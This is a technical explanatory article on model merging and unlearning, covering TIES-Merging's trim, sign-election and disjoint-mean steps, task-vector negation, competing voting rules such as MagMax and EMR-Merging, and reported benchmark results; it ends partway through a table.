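# Sign election and sign-consensus masking in model merging and unlearning

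## Weight updates, their signs, and what averaging loses

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts to determine what a network computes. Merging requires no further training, and the merged model is as small and fast as any one of the originals. Developers use it to combine the abilities of several models. They also reverse the arithmetic for machine unlearning, which aims to remove an ability, or the influence of certain data, from a model. Sign election and sign-consensus masking are two rules for doing this arithmetic weight by weight. Both compare whether training raised or lowered a given weight in each model.

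The ingredients usually come from fine-tuning. A developer takes a base model, which has already gone through training on a large and general body of data, and continues training it for a while on a smaller set, such as photographs of cars or questions about medicine. Going back to the same base and fine-tuning on something else produces another model with exactly the same layout, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other and in the base. If θ_base stands for the base model's weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning, the weight update is

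τ = θ_ft − θ_base

with one entry per weight. Where the base has 1.30 and the fine-tuned model has 1.10, the entry is −0.20. Much of the literature calls τ a "task vector".

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) splits each entry into a sign and a magnitude, whose product is the entry. The sign is +1 if fine-tuning raised the weight, −1 if it lowered it and 0 if it left it unchanged, and the magnitude is the size of the change. The paper interprets the sign as the direction that reduces the loss (the measure of error that training tries to lower) on the fine-tuning task. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), gives this interpretation some support by showing that, under standard assumptions, an update approximates a gradient, the set of slopes that training follows downhill.

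A small weight update can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and P (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions. The update's norm, a measure of its overall size, was only 0.44% of the norm of the weights, yet accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6%.

### Adding and subtracting updates

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, which treats updates as things to add to a model or take away from it. Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, write both operations in one line:

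θ_new = θ_base ± λτ

Here the scaling coefficient λ sets how much of the update to apply. Adding λτ gives the model an ability, and adding the sum of several updates can give it several abilities. Subtracting λτ, called negation, removes the ability that the update added.

To make a model worse at a task by negation, one first trains a copy to do the task well. This shows which weights change and in which direction, and the update is then subtracted from the original weights. Kim and colleagues describe an example with CLIP, a vision-language model that can classify images into categories without special training for them. Fine-tuning CLIP on a data set of cars and subtracting the update reduces its accuracy on cars while largely preserving its accuracy on ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday images. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses of negation against toxic or untruthful output,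 social bias and hallucination.

Editing a model's weights can remove one ability and leave the rest in place. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute this to "weight disentanglement", meaning that different directions of change in the weights govern the model's behavior on different tasks. Where those directions overlap, an edit meant for one task also affects others.

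The choice of λ matters in both operations. With a single update and a plus sign, λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. With several updates, λ = 1 no longer gives back a fine-tuned model. Khan and colleagues took a general fine-tune of Laya and four specialist versions, each trained to fix one weakness, such as following misleading instructions planted in the text. They added the four specialist changes to the general model at different values of λ. At λ = 0.25, which amounts to averaging the four, the merged model kept 52% of the specialists' gains. At λ = 0.5 it kept 75%. At λ = 1, the full sum, it kept only 42%, and its general accuracy fell by 9 points. The 42% is a loose estimate, with an interval from 3% to 63%, but the drop in general accuracy is much larger than the noise. Merging takes less compute than further training, but fine-tuning one model on all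 the data together beat every merge they tried.

For negation, developers find λ by trial. Kim and colleagues note that earlier work tests 20 values for every fine-tuned model. They also found that the fine-tuning settings that best preserved CLIP's other abilities tended to produce poor forgetting, and vice versa.

### Why the models need a common base

Setting λ = 1/n for n updates gives the same result as averaging the n models' weights directly, because all n models share the same base. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, did this with models that had learned the same task under different training settings. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times and averaged all 72 models, which they call a uniform soup. This soup scored 79.97% on ImageNet, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%, but it scored 51.45% against that model's 47.83% on five collections of unusual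 images, such as sketches. Their "greedy" soup goes through the models from best to worst and keeps each one only if the averaged model does not get worse on held-out data. It scored 81.03% on ImageNet and 50.75% on the unusual images.

It is somewhat surprising that averaging weights works at all, because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, and the point halfway between two good networks need not be a good network. For networks trained separately, it usually isn't. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of an image classifier from the same random starting weights, changing only the order and random alteration of the training images. They then tested networks on the straight line between the two results. For all but the smallest architecture, error along the line rose to the level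 of random guessing. They repeated the experiment with copies that shared the early part of training before splitting. For ResNet-20, a small image network, sharing 3% of the training was enough to remove the rise in error, while the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%.

Fine-tuning from a common base takes this situation further, since the models share all of the base's training and diverge only at the end. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier (no rise in error along the line) between two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but a clear one between two models trained from random weights, even when those random weights were identical. The fine-tuned pair also stayed much closer together, at a distance of 178 on a data set of clip art, against 822 for the pair trained from random weights.

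*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) builds on the fact that swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's output. A modest network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 such reorderings. Suppose unit 5 detects wheels in one network, but unit 90 does so in a separately trained network. Averaging the two weight by weight turns unit 5 into half a wheel detector and half something else. Comparing the signs of their updates would be just as meaningless, because the same weight plays a different role in each model. Fine-tuned models inherit the base model's arrangement of units, and small updates are unlikely to scramble it. Two networks that share only a random start have no such arrangement to inherit, because their units have not yet taken on roles when their training diverges.

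There are ways around this, though none is yet routine. Ainsworth and colleagues reorder the units of one network to match the other before averaging, and with wide enough networks they removed the barrier between two separately trained ResNets. A retest in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found a much larger loss of performance than they had reported. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) showed that very wide networks need no reordering, but its ResNet-20 was 32 times the normal width, and the average still lost almost 3 points of accuracy on a small image data set. For ordinary models, a shared pre-trained start matters more than any other factor, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) advises.

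Merging can still fail when models share a common base. Wortsman and colleagues point out that a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger, can carry a model out of the region of low error that the others share. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this effect in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They continued training one small language model on Japanese web text and a copy of it on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens (word fragments) each, merging the pair did no harm. They then trained both further at five times the learning rate. Each model improved in its own domain, but the plain merge fell 20.3 points below the base.

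### Six weights and their plain average

When models share a base, we can compare their updates entry by entry. The table below shows how six weights, A to F, changed from the base model in three fine-tuned models. The numbers are invented and much larger than real updates would be.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Model 2 | +0.6 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
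| Model 3 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Plain average | +0.70 | +0.03 | −0.27 | +0.13 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Average magnitude | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The models' changes to A agree, so the average is a fair summary of all three. At B, models 1 and 3 raised the weight by 0.6 and 0.4, but model 2 lowered it by 0.9. The changes sum to +0.1, so their average is only 0.03. Fine-tuning moved B almost as far as it moved A, yet the merged model has practically the base model's value there and keeps none of the three changes. Averaging also loses most of the change at E, where the changes average 0.43 in size and only 0.10 is left.

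Weights B and E have sign conflicts, meaning some of their updates are positive and others negative. Yadav and colleagues point out that averaging can also lose information without a conflict. If a weight matters to one model and barely moved in the others, the small changes dilute the large one. C is a mild case, where Model 1 lowered the weight by 0.5 and the average lowers it by about half that.

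Lee and colleagues give an exact measure of the loss at each weight, the mean of the squared updates minus the square of the mean update. This equals the variance of the updates across models. At A, it is 0.497 − 0.490 = 0.007, a loss of about 1% of the mean square. At B, it is 0.443 − 0.001 = 0.442, a loss of more than 99%. C loses 29% even though all three signs agree. Lee and colleagues divide the loss into cancellation, which comes from opposing changes of similar size, and dispersion, which is everything else. By their formula, cancellation accounts for all of the loss at B, about four-fifths of the loss at E, and none of the loss at C.

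Sign conflicts are common in real models. Yadav and colleagues took updates from eleven tasks, kept only the largest fifth of each, and counted the conflicts. They found conflicts even between two models of the same task, and more with every model they added. Khan and colleagues compared their specialist models in pairs and found opposite signs at about a third of the weights that both had changed. Among weights in the largest fifth for both, the share was about 12%. These two figures probably understate the conflict between unrelated models, because Khan and colleagues measured all the specialists' changes from one shared reference model, which by itself pushes the signs toward agreement.

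Plain averaging across different tasks can substantially reduce performance. For T5-large, a language model, Yadav and colleagues report that the separate fine-tuned models averaged 88.8% on their tasks, while the plain average of the models scored 59.6%. For a large vision model, the figures were 94.2% and 79.6%. These drops don't measure the effect of sign conflict alone, because averaging also shrinks every change that only one model needed.

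Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against blaming signs for failed merges. Of 22 merges of language models, 7 scored far below the base model, and merges with more sign disagreement tended to fail less. Cancellation accounted for 72% of the loss in one merge of eight fine-tuned models, yet that merge scored 68.0 against the base's 68.1. A merge of a coding model and its instruction-following variant had almost no cancellation and fell from 68.1 to 39.3. A score based on the total variance, scaled by λ, flagged five of the seven failures and no harmless merge, but it missed this coding pair. The size of the changes seems to determine whether a merge breaks the model. "Harmless" here means only that the merge stays near or above the base. When opposing updates cancel, the merged model stays close to the base, so it counts as harmless even though it may have lost what fine-tuning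 taught.

Signs can help with that loss by answering two questions. The first is which direction the merged weight should take when the models disagree, as at B and E. TIES-Merging takes a vote at each weight and averages only the updates on the winning side. The second is which changes all the models share, as at A, C, D and F. Someone who wants to subtract what the models learned from a data set may care only about these shared changes. The sign-consensus mask in NegMerge keeps them and sets the change at every contested weight to zero. At B, the vote produces a sizeable move in one direction, while the mask produces no move.

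## How TIES-Merging elects a sign for each parameter

TIES-Merging, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", combines several fine-tuned models into one that should handle all of their tasks. The method, by Yadav and colleagues, starts from the base weights and the weight updates τ_1 to τ_n of n models. It applies three steps at every weight, followed by a final scaling, and uses data only to choose the settings.

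### Trim, elect, average

Trimming keeps the k% of entries with the largest magnitude in each update and sets the rest to zero, with k usually 20. Yadav and colleagues justified this by showing that a fine-tuned model still performs well without most of its small changes. Trimming also stops those small changes from diluting other models' large ones. τ̂_i denotes the trimmed update i.

Implementations differ in how they rank the entries. Khan and colleagues ranked them within each weight tensor (one block of weights, such as a single layer's matrix), so every block keeps the top fifth of its entries. FusionBench, a software library that includes the method of Yadav and colleagues, ranks all the entries in the update together, so a block whose changes are all small can lose every one of them.

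The sign election comes next. At weight p, the program adds up the trimmed entries of all the models and takes the sign of the total:

m_p = sgn(τ̂_1,p + τ̂_2,p + … + τ̂_n,p)

*Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, a NeurIPS summary by Yadav, Tam and colleagues, describes merging as a vote in which models may disagree or abstain. A model abstains on a parameter when trimming has set its change to zero. The remaining votes are weighted by magnitude, so one change of −0.9 outweighs two changes of +0.4. The elected sign is positive when the positive changes have a larger total magnitude than the negative ones.

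Finally, the disjoint mean averages the winning side only. If A_p is the set of models whose trimmed entry has the elected sign m_p, then

τ_merged,p = (1/|A_p|) Σ τ̂_i,p, summing over the models i in A_p

The divisor is the number of models whose update to the parameter has the elected sign. Models whose update has the opposite sign or is zero after trimming are left out of the average, so the divisor may be far smaller than n. The merged model is θ_base + λτ_merged. Kim and colleagues also negated the merged update as a baseline in their unlearning experiments.

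### Running the steps on six weights

The example uses six invented weights, A to F. Each of the three models keeps its three largest changes, so k is 50%.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, trimmed | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2, trimmed | +0.6 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Model 3, trimmed | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Sum | +2.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
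| Elected sign | + | + | − | none | − | none |
| Disjoint mean | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Plain average, untrimmed | +0.70 | +0.03 | −0.27 | +0.13 | −0.10 | +0.20 |

At parameter A, the models agree and the result matches the plain average. At parameter B, models 1 and 3 raise the weight by a combined 1.0, while Model 2 lowers it by 0.9. Because the positive total is slightly larger, TIES-Merging discards Model 2's change and raises the merged weight by 0.5, whereas plain averaging barely changes it.

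Trimming removed the small changes that Models 2 and 3 made to C. Model 1's −0.5 therefore determines the sign alone and goes into the merge without being averaged with the other models' values.

The elected sign at E is negative because Model 3's −0.6 outweighs Model 2's +0.5. Model 1 also lowered E, by 0.2, but trimming removed that change because it was too small. D and F end at zero even though all three models raised them, because no model's change to either weight was among its three largest.

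The sum of the trimmed entries has the same sign as their average, so the election never moves a weight in a different direction than averaging the trimmed updates would. It only determines which changes to discard, and therefore how far the weight moves. In the example, the merged update has a norm of 1.16, about 47% larger than the plain average's 0.79, which matters when choosing λ.

When the vote is close, a small change in one model can also cause a large change in the merged result. Suppose Model 2 had lowered B by 1.1 instead of 0.9. The sum would be −0.1, so the negative sign would win and the merged change at B, now taken from Model 2 alone, would go from +0.5 to −1.1. The plain average would only move from +0.03 to −0.03. Model 2 would determine the sign even though the other two models raised B, because the vote sums the signed changes instead of counting models.

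### When there are only two models

McClendon (2026) describes how the vote works with two models in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. If both changes survive trimming and have the same sign, the merge averages them. If their signs conflict, there is no majority, so the merge keeps the change with the larger magnitude and discards the other.

*SimMerge* (2026) writes out a two-model version case by case, with one small difference. It applies a fixed threshold and blends two entries that agree in sign as long as the larger one passes, even if the smaller one fails. In TIES-Merging, trimming removes the smaller entry, so the larger one enters the merge at full strength.

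The larger-change-wins rule is sensible to the extent that size indicates importance. McClendon trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. One was trained on the easier tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of errands across simulated phone apps, and the other on the harder ones. The two updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and their signs agreed about half the time. About half of the weights that survive trimming in both models therefore have conflicting signs, and McClendon calls the choice between the two signs arbitrary.

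On 168 test tasks, the TIES merge was statistically indistinguishable from the two source models, a merge made with a different rule, and a model trained on both sets of tasks. But all of these models completed only 12–16% of the tasks, and many differed by only one or two tasks, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect of the merging rule.

The rule looks riskier when one update is much larger than the other. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained to imitate written solutions and the other trained by reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check. The imitation update had about 30 times the norm of the reinforcement-learning update, and the two had opposite signs at 45% of weights. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the TIES merge scored 37.8, below both the imitation model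 (44.1) and the reinforcement-learning model (45.5).

Yuan and colleagues blame the gap in size between the updates, which lets the imitation update determine the sign in nearly every conflict. The gap can't be the only cause, because a merge that simply followed the imitation update should score about as well as the imitation model. The averaging step may be part of the cause. When a large change x is merged with a change of x/30 in the same direction, their mean is about 0.52x. When the smaller change has the opposite sign, the merge keeps x in full. So among weights that survive trimming in both updates, the merged model gets the imitation update at full strength where the updates disagree in sign and at about half strength where they agree.

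A variant of the merge in the same experiments also counts against the size explanation. Yuan and colleagues replaced the trimming step with one that scales each trimmed update back up to its original norm. The 30-fold gap between the updates remained, yet the score rose to 48.4, above both source models. Trimming had weakened the updates, and restoring their strength seems to have mattered more than balancing the vote. Still, unequal sizes cause problems in other merges. *DisTaC* (2025) reports that adding a single update with a large norm worsened every merging method it tested, by up to 14%.

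Trimming removes many conflicts between two models before any vote takes place. Yuan and colleagues kept only the top 10% of the reinforcement-learning update and counted how often the imitation update opposed it. The share was 48% with the full imitation update and 7% with only its top 10%. Most of that drop occurs because the trimmed imitation update is zero at most of the weights where the reinforcement-learning update survives, so the two can't conflict there. The drop therefore shows that large changes often fall on different weights, not that they tend to agree.

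### What the merged models scored in 2023

Yadav and colleagues tested the method on language and image models. They fine-tuned two sizes of Google's T5 language model, T5-base and T5-large, on seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase detection and working out what a pronoun refers to. They also fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP on eight image datasets, including cars and satellite photographs. They adapted T0-3B, a relative of T5 with 3 billion weights, to eleven language tasks using (IA)³, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains only a few short vectors that scale its internal signals, so the merging rules operate on those vectors.

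In each case they merged all the task models into one and averaged its accuracy over the tasks. They used validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings) to pick λ for task arithmetic and both λ and k for TIES-Merging.

| Merged models | Separate models | One model trained on all tasks | Task arithmetic | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B with (IA)³, 11 tasks | 71.4 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
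| T5-base, 7 tasks | 82.8 | 83.6 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large, 7 tasks | 88.8 | 88.1 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 90.5 | 88.9 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | 94.2 | 93.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES-Merging beat task arithmetic in every row, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Both methods had a tuned λ, so the gains don't simply reflect a better choice of scale. But they are small compared with the 5 to 17 points by which the merged models still fell short of the separate ones. Training one model on all the tasks also beat every merge by a wide margin.

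TIES-Merging also beat the next-best method on six tasks that none of the source models had trained on, by 1.0 point with T5-base and 4.4 points with T5-large. Its advantage over plain averaging grew as the number of merged models rose from two to seven. This fits the mechanism, since merging more models brings more conflicts and more dilution.

Developers often have no data for tuning. For that case, Yadav and colleagues fixed k at 20% and λ at 1, and gave task arithmetic a fixed default too. TIES-Merging still scored higher than task arithmetic on T5-large (74.4 against 73.5) and on both CLIP models. It led by 12 points on the smaller CLIP model, but much of that lead came from a poor default for task arithmetic, which scored 60.4, below the 65.8 from plain averaging.

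On T5-base, TIES-Merging scored 69.7 before tuning, below task arithmetic's 73.2. Tuning raised TIES-Merging to 73.9 and left task arithmetic unchanged. On this model, tuning therefore improved TIES-Merging by 4.2 points, while the two tuned methods differed by 0.7.

### Choosing λ after an election

λ is harder to choose than its default of 1 suggests, partly because its meaning differs between programs. By default, FusionBench's version of the algorithm by Yadav and colleagues sums the changes that match the elected sign instead of averaging them. On the six weights, summing gives +2.1 at A, +1.0 at B, −0.5 at C and −0.6 at E, and the merged update has about twice the norm of the one from the disjoint mean. The library's documentation accordingly puts the best λ near 0.3 for both CLIP and a version of T5, and shows accuracy eventually dropping below the base model's as λ grows.

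No single λ turns the sum into the disjoint mean. Dividing the sums by three gives +0.7 at A, as before, but only −0.17 at C, because this again shrinks a change that only one model made. Summing therefore gives more weight to changes that many models share, while the disjoint mean treats a lone change and a shared one of the same average size alike. Copying λ from one implementation to the other will produce a different model, and possibly a bad one.

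The best λ also varies with the models. Khan and colleagues merged their four specialist versions of Laya with a disjoint mean and found that the merged model kept 36% of the specialists' gains at λ = 0.5, 64% at 1 and 76% at 1.5, with no loss of general accuracy. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, fell steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, whatever the value of k. The study used 0.1 for its main experiments, a value at which the merged model differs little from the base.

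According to the study, cancellation keeps a plain sum close to the base model even at a large λ. TIES-Merging drops the changes that oppose the elected sign, so its update grows quickly with λ. Preserving changes that would otherwise cancel, as at weight B, helps the merged model if those changes are useful and hurts it if they mostly disrupt the base model.

### How much the election itself contributes

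To measure the effect of each step, Yadav and colleagues removed one at a time and scored the merged models on validation data. "No election" means averaging every entry that survives trimming, whatever its sign. "No disjoint mean" means including the zeros left by trimming in the average, and "no scaling" means setting λ = 1.

| | T5-base | T0-3B with (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIES-Merging | 74.5 | 70.7 |
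| No trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| No disjoint mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| No scaling | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Removing the election lowered the score by 1.4 points on T5-base and 1.1 on T0-3B. The election therefore helps, but less than λ and the disjoint mean do. On T0-3B, tuning λ raised the score by almost five times as much as the election did. Much of the method's gain comes from averaging each weight without the models whose updates to it were trimmed to zero, which would help even if no two models ever disagreed on a sign.

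Khan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2026 with Laya's four specialists. Trimming alone kept 31% of the specialists' gains, a plain average kept 52%, election alone kept 59%, and trimming and election together kept 64%. The ranking suggests that election accounts for most of the improvement over the plain average and trimming adds a little, but the margins of error are wide, at 44–72% for election alone and 38–64% for the plain average.

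Another, simpler explanation for the election's advantage in that experiment is that discarding values with the losing sign makes the merged update larger. The plain average was probably too small, since doubling it to λ = 0.5 raised the share kept to 75%. The best TIES setting reached only 76%. Khan and colleagues chose both settings using the test questions, which inflates both figures equally. For these models, which had trained on mostly the same data, the election helped little once the plain sum had a good λ.

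### How far the right signs would go

How much the election helps depends on how much signs matter and how often the vote picks the right one. Yadav and colleagues tested how much signs matter by reversing them. In each of the eleven (IA)³ models, they flipped the signs of the largest changes from training, so that a signal that training had turned up was turned down by the same amount. In a separate run, they flipped the smallest changes. Flipping the largest changes made accuracy collapse, while flipping the smallest had little effect.

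The sign-flipping test shows that the direction of large changes matters a great deal, but it doesn't quite support the claim in the TIES-Merging conference summary that sign is more important than size. Flipping a change of 0.8 moves the weight by 1.6, while flipping a change of 0.01 moves it by 0.02, so the damage from flipping large changes is partly due to how far the weights move. The test also supports trimming before voting, because the sign of a small change carries little information and little is lost by leaving out its vote.

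In a better test, Yadav and colleagues took an (IA)³ model trained on all eleven tasks together and recorded whether that training had raised or lowered each parameter. They treated these signs as the correct ones and used them in place of the elected signs, but otherwise merged the eleven separately trained models as usual. The magnitudes still came entirely from the separate models.

Supplying the signs raised accuracy from 66.4 to 72.0. The jointly trained model scored 73.1, so this closed 5.6 points of the 6.7-point gap between the ordinary merge and joint training. The merged model also scored slightly higher than the separate models, which averaged 71.4 on their own tasks.

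This result shows that separate fine-tuning had found good enough magnitudes, and that most of the merge's shortfall came from wrong signs. The elected sign must therefore be wrong often, or at least wrong for the parameters that matter. The magnitude-weighted sum of separate updates only estimates what training on all the tasks together would have done, and here the errors in that estimate accounted for a 5.6-point loss.

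However, the recorded signs also contain the joint model's information about which changes to leave out altogether. The disjoint mean excludes any model that moved a weight against the recorded sign, and if every model did so, the merged change is zero. (IA)³ also trains very few parameters, each of which scales an entire internal signal. One wrong sign there probably does more damage than one among the hundreds of millions of weights in a fully fine-tuned model, so the gain might be smaller for T5 or CLIP.

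Taking the signs from a model trained on all the tasks at once isn't practical, because that model already scores higher than the merge, 73.1 against 72.0. People merge models because they can't pool the data or don't want to pay for joint training.

Yadav and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the joint model's signs from only 32 examples per task. The merged model then scored 67.7, a gain of 1.3 points over the ordinary vote and less than a quarter of the gain from the true signs. Unlike the ordinary vote, this method requires examples from all eleven tasks.

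## Other voting rules, and how sign election compares in later tests

TIES-Merging resolves a sign conflict by choosing the sign with the larger total change and averaging the changes that have that sign. Other rules give each model one vote, keep only the largest change, or count how many tasks need the weight. In the example, two of these rules move weight B in opposite directions. Since 2023, researchers have compared several of these rules on more models and much larger ones, and sign election looks weaker in those tests than it did at first.

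### One vote per model

In a head count, each model that changed a weight has one vote, whatever the size of its change. PEFT, a library for fine-tuning a model through small add-on modules, can merge those modules by either kind of vote. Hugging Face's *Model merge* documentation lists the magnitude vote ("total") as the default and the head count ("frequency") as the alternative. In MindNLP's *merge utils*, a port of the same code, "total" adds up the changes and "frequency" adds up only their signs. A merging script in PaddlePaddle, Baidu's deep-learning platform, has two similar options, "sum" (the default) and "count".

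Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a toolkit that developers have used for thousands of merges, offers several methods that include a sign election. These include plain TIES, a variant that drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate (DARE), and another that drops both the largest and the smallest changes (Model Breadcrumbs). The toolkit's overview doesn't list an option to choose between a magnitude vote and a head count.

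The two votes often agree. At B, two of the three models raised the weight, so the head count and the magnitude vote both elect the positive sign and give a merged change of +0.5. If Model 2 had lowered B by 1.1 instead of 0.9, the magnitude vote would elect the negative sign, but the head count would still give +0.5. A head count therefore keeps the majority's sign even when one model's changes are much larger than the others'.

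A head count has its own problems. At E, trimming removed Model 1's change and left one vote on each side, so the program needs a rule for breaking ties. With only two models, every conflict is a tie, so a head count would not have helped Yuan and colleagues, whose imitation update was 30 times larger than their reinforcement-learning update. A head count also gives a tiny change that survives trimming the same vote as a large one.

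### Keeping the largest change

EMR-Merging ("elect, mask and rescale") elects a sign by total magnitude, as TIES-Merging does, but it skips the trimming and takes the largest change on the winning side instead of the average. It gives +0.6 at B and −0.6 at E. FusionBench's version of TIES-Merging can also take the largest change, through an option called "max".

*EMR-Merging* (2024) tested its steps separately on the smaller CLIP model and the eight image tasks of the 2023 experiments. This election alone scored 59.3%, below the 65.8% from plain averaging. Shrinking the merged update to a suitable size for each task raised the score to 71.9%, so part of the problem is that picking the largest change at every weight makes the update too big.

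Most of the method's performance comes from a mask for each task, with one bit per weight. The mask removes the shared change wherever its sign is opposite to that of the task's own change. A single number per task, the rescaler, then restores the average size of the changes. In the example, Model 2 loses the shared change at B and E because it moved those weights the other way. The mask doesn't bring back Model 2's own −0.9 at B, so that weight stays at its base value. Model 2's rescaler of 1.33 enlarges the four remaining changes to compensate.

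With masks and rescalers, the score rose to 88.7%, close to the 90.5% of the separate models. But the result is no longer one merged model, because the program assembles different weights for each task and has to know which task an input belongs to. Each mask takes 1/32 of the space of a full model. The 88.7% can therefore fairly be compared with the score from storing eight models, but not with that of a TIES merge, which uses the same weights for all eight tasks.

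MagMax skips the sign election and keeps the change with the largest magnitude at each weight, whatever its sign, so it gives −0.9 at B, where TIES-Merging gives +0.5. With two models, both rules keep the larger change wherever the signs conflict. Where the signs match, TIES-Merging averages the two changes, while MagMax takes the larger.

*MagMax* (2024) applies the rule to continual learning, in which a model has to learn new tasks without losing old ones. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the previous round's model, but MagMax measures every update from the original base. Later updates thus contain much of what earlier rounds changed, which probably leaves the rule fewer sign conflicts to settle. The rule also needs little memory because, as *Tunable MAGMAX* (2026) explains, the program can keep one merged update and compare it with each new one. *Tunable MAGMAX* also extends the method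 to account for how much each task matters to the user, which MagMax does not do.

### Counting the tasks that use a weight

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, count how many tasks a merged change is useful to. They first add up all the updates, giving τ_sum. A task t "uses" a weight if

|τ_t| ≥ c_t · |τ_sum − τ_t|

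where c_t is a cutoff that they tune for each task on validation data. With a cutoff of 1, the test has a simple meaning. It checks whether the summed change is at least as close to the task's own change as no change at all would be. The merged model keeps the summed change at weights that at least k tasks use, usually with k = 2, and resets the others to the base. Wang and colleagues call a weight "selfish" if only one task uses it and "catastrophic" if none does.

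At B the sum is +0.1. With a cutoff of 1, models 1 and 3 pass and model 2 fails, so B survives with a change of +0.1. At E the sum is −0.3, and models 1 and 3 pass again. The table compares the rules, with every scaling coefficient set to 1.

| Rule | B | E |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| TIES-Merging, magnitude vote | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| TIES-Merging, head count | +0.5 | tie |
| EMR-Merging, before the masks | +0.6 | −0.6 |
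| MagMax | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Wang and colleagues' consensus | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The rule depends on direction only indirectly, through the sum, and can behave in ways its name doesn't suggest. At a cutoff of 1 it drops A, C, D and F, the four weights at which all three models agree on the sign. At A the sum is +2.1, while the models' own changes are +0.8, +0.6 and +0.7, so leaving the weight unchanged would be closer to each of them than adding the sum. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 brings back A and F but not C or D. The rule doesn't measure agreement in sign, and its results here depend heavily on how the cutoffs are tuned.

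Filtering often helps in practice. Wang and colleagues used a variant of T5-large to merge models for the seven language tasks of the 2023 study, then for eight question-answering tasks. Filtering the plain sum raised accuracy from 71.9% to 73.5% on the first set and from 63.8% to 68.6% on the second. Filtering a TIES merge raised it from 69.6% to 71.0% and from 62.8% to 69.1%. Before filtering, TIES-Merging trailed the plain sum on both sets. In 2023 it had led by 3.6 points on the same seven tasks, but with different fine-tuned models, so a lead of that size may not carry over to other models.

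Sign election did better in tests with CLIP. On eight image tasks, TIES-Merging beat the plain sum by 4.3 points on the smaller model and 2.1 on the larger one, and it matched or slightly beat the filtered sum. The filtered sum overtook it as the number of tasks grew. At twenty tasks, the filtered sum scored 65.4% against 63.4% for TIES-Merging on the smaller model, and 78.9% against 75.7% on the larger.

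The best threshold also depends on the merging rule. The plain sum usually does best with k = 2, but TIES-Merging does best with k = 1, which removes only the weights that no task uses. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the trimming and the election, which leave more weights that only one task uses. Setting k = 2 removes those weights, and with them many of the changes that TIES-Merging was designed to preserve.

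Newer methods still count tasks. *CALM* (2025) uses unlabeled examples to find the parts of each update that also suit the other tasks. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) gives each task a mask that excludes a merged change when conflicting contributions from other tasks dominate it, and keeps a change only if it passes at least k of these masks.

### Larger language models

The 2023 experiments used models with at most 3 billion weights. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested models with up to 64 billion. They used four sizes of Google's PaLM-2, each in two versions, one only pre-trained and one also instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests in general. They fine-tuned each of these eight base models on eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis, and merged two, four, six or eight of the resulting models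 by four rules. They tested each combination with three random choices of tasks, for 384 merges in all.

The table shows the merges of eight models. A score of 1 means that the merged model does as well on each task as the model fine-tuned for it.

| Base model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, 1 billion weights | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Instruction-tuned, 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
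| Instruction-tuned, 24 billion | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Instruction-tuned, 64 billion | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pre-trained only, 1 billion | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
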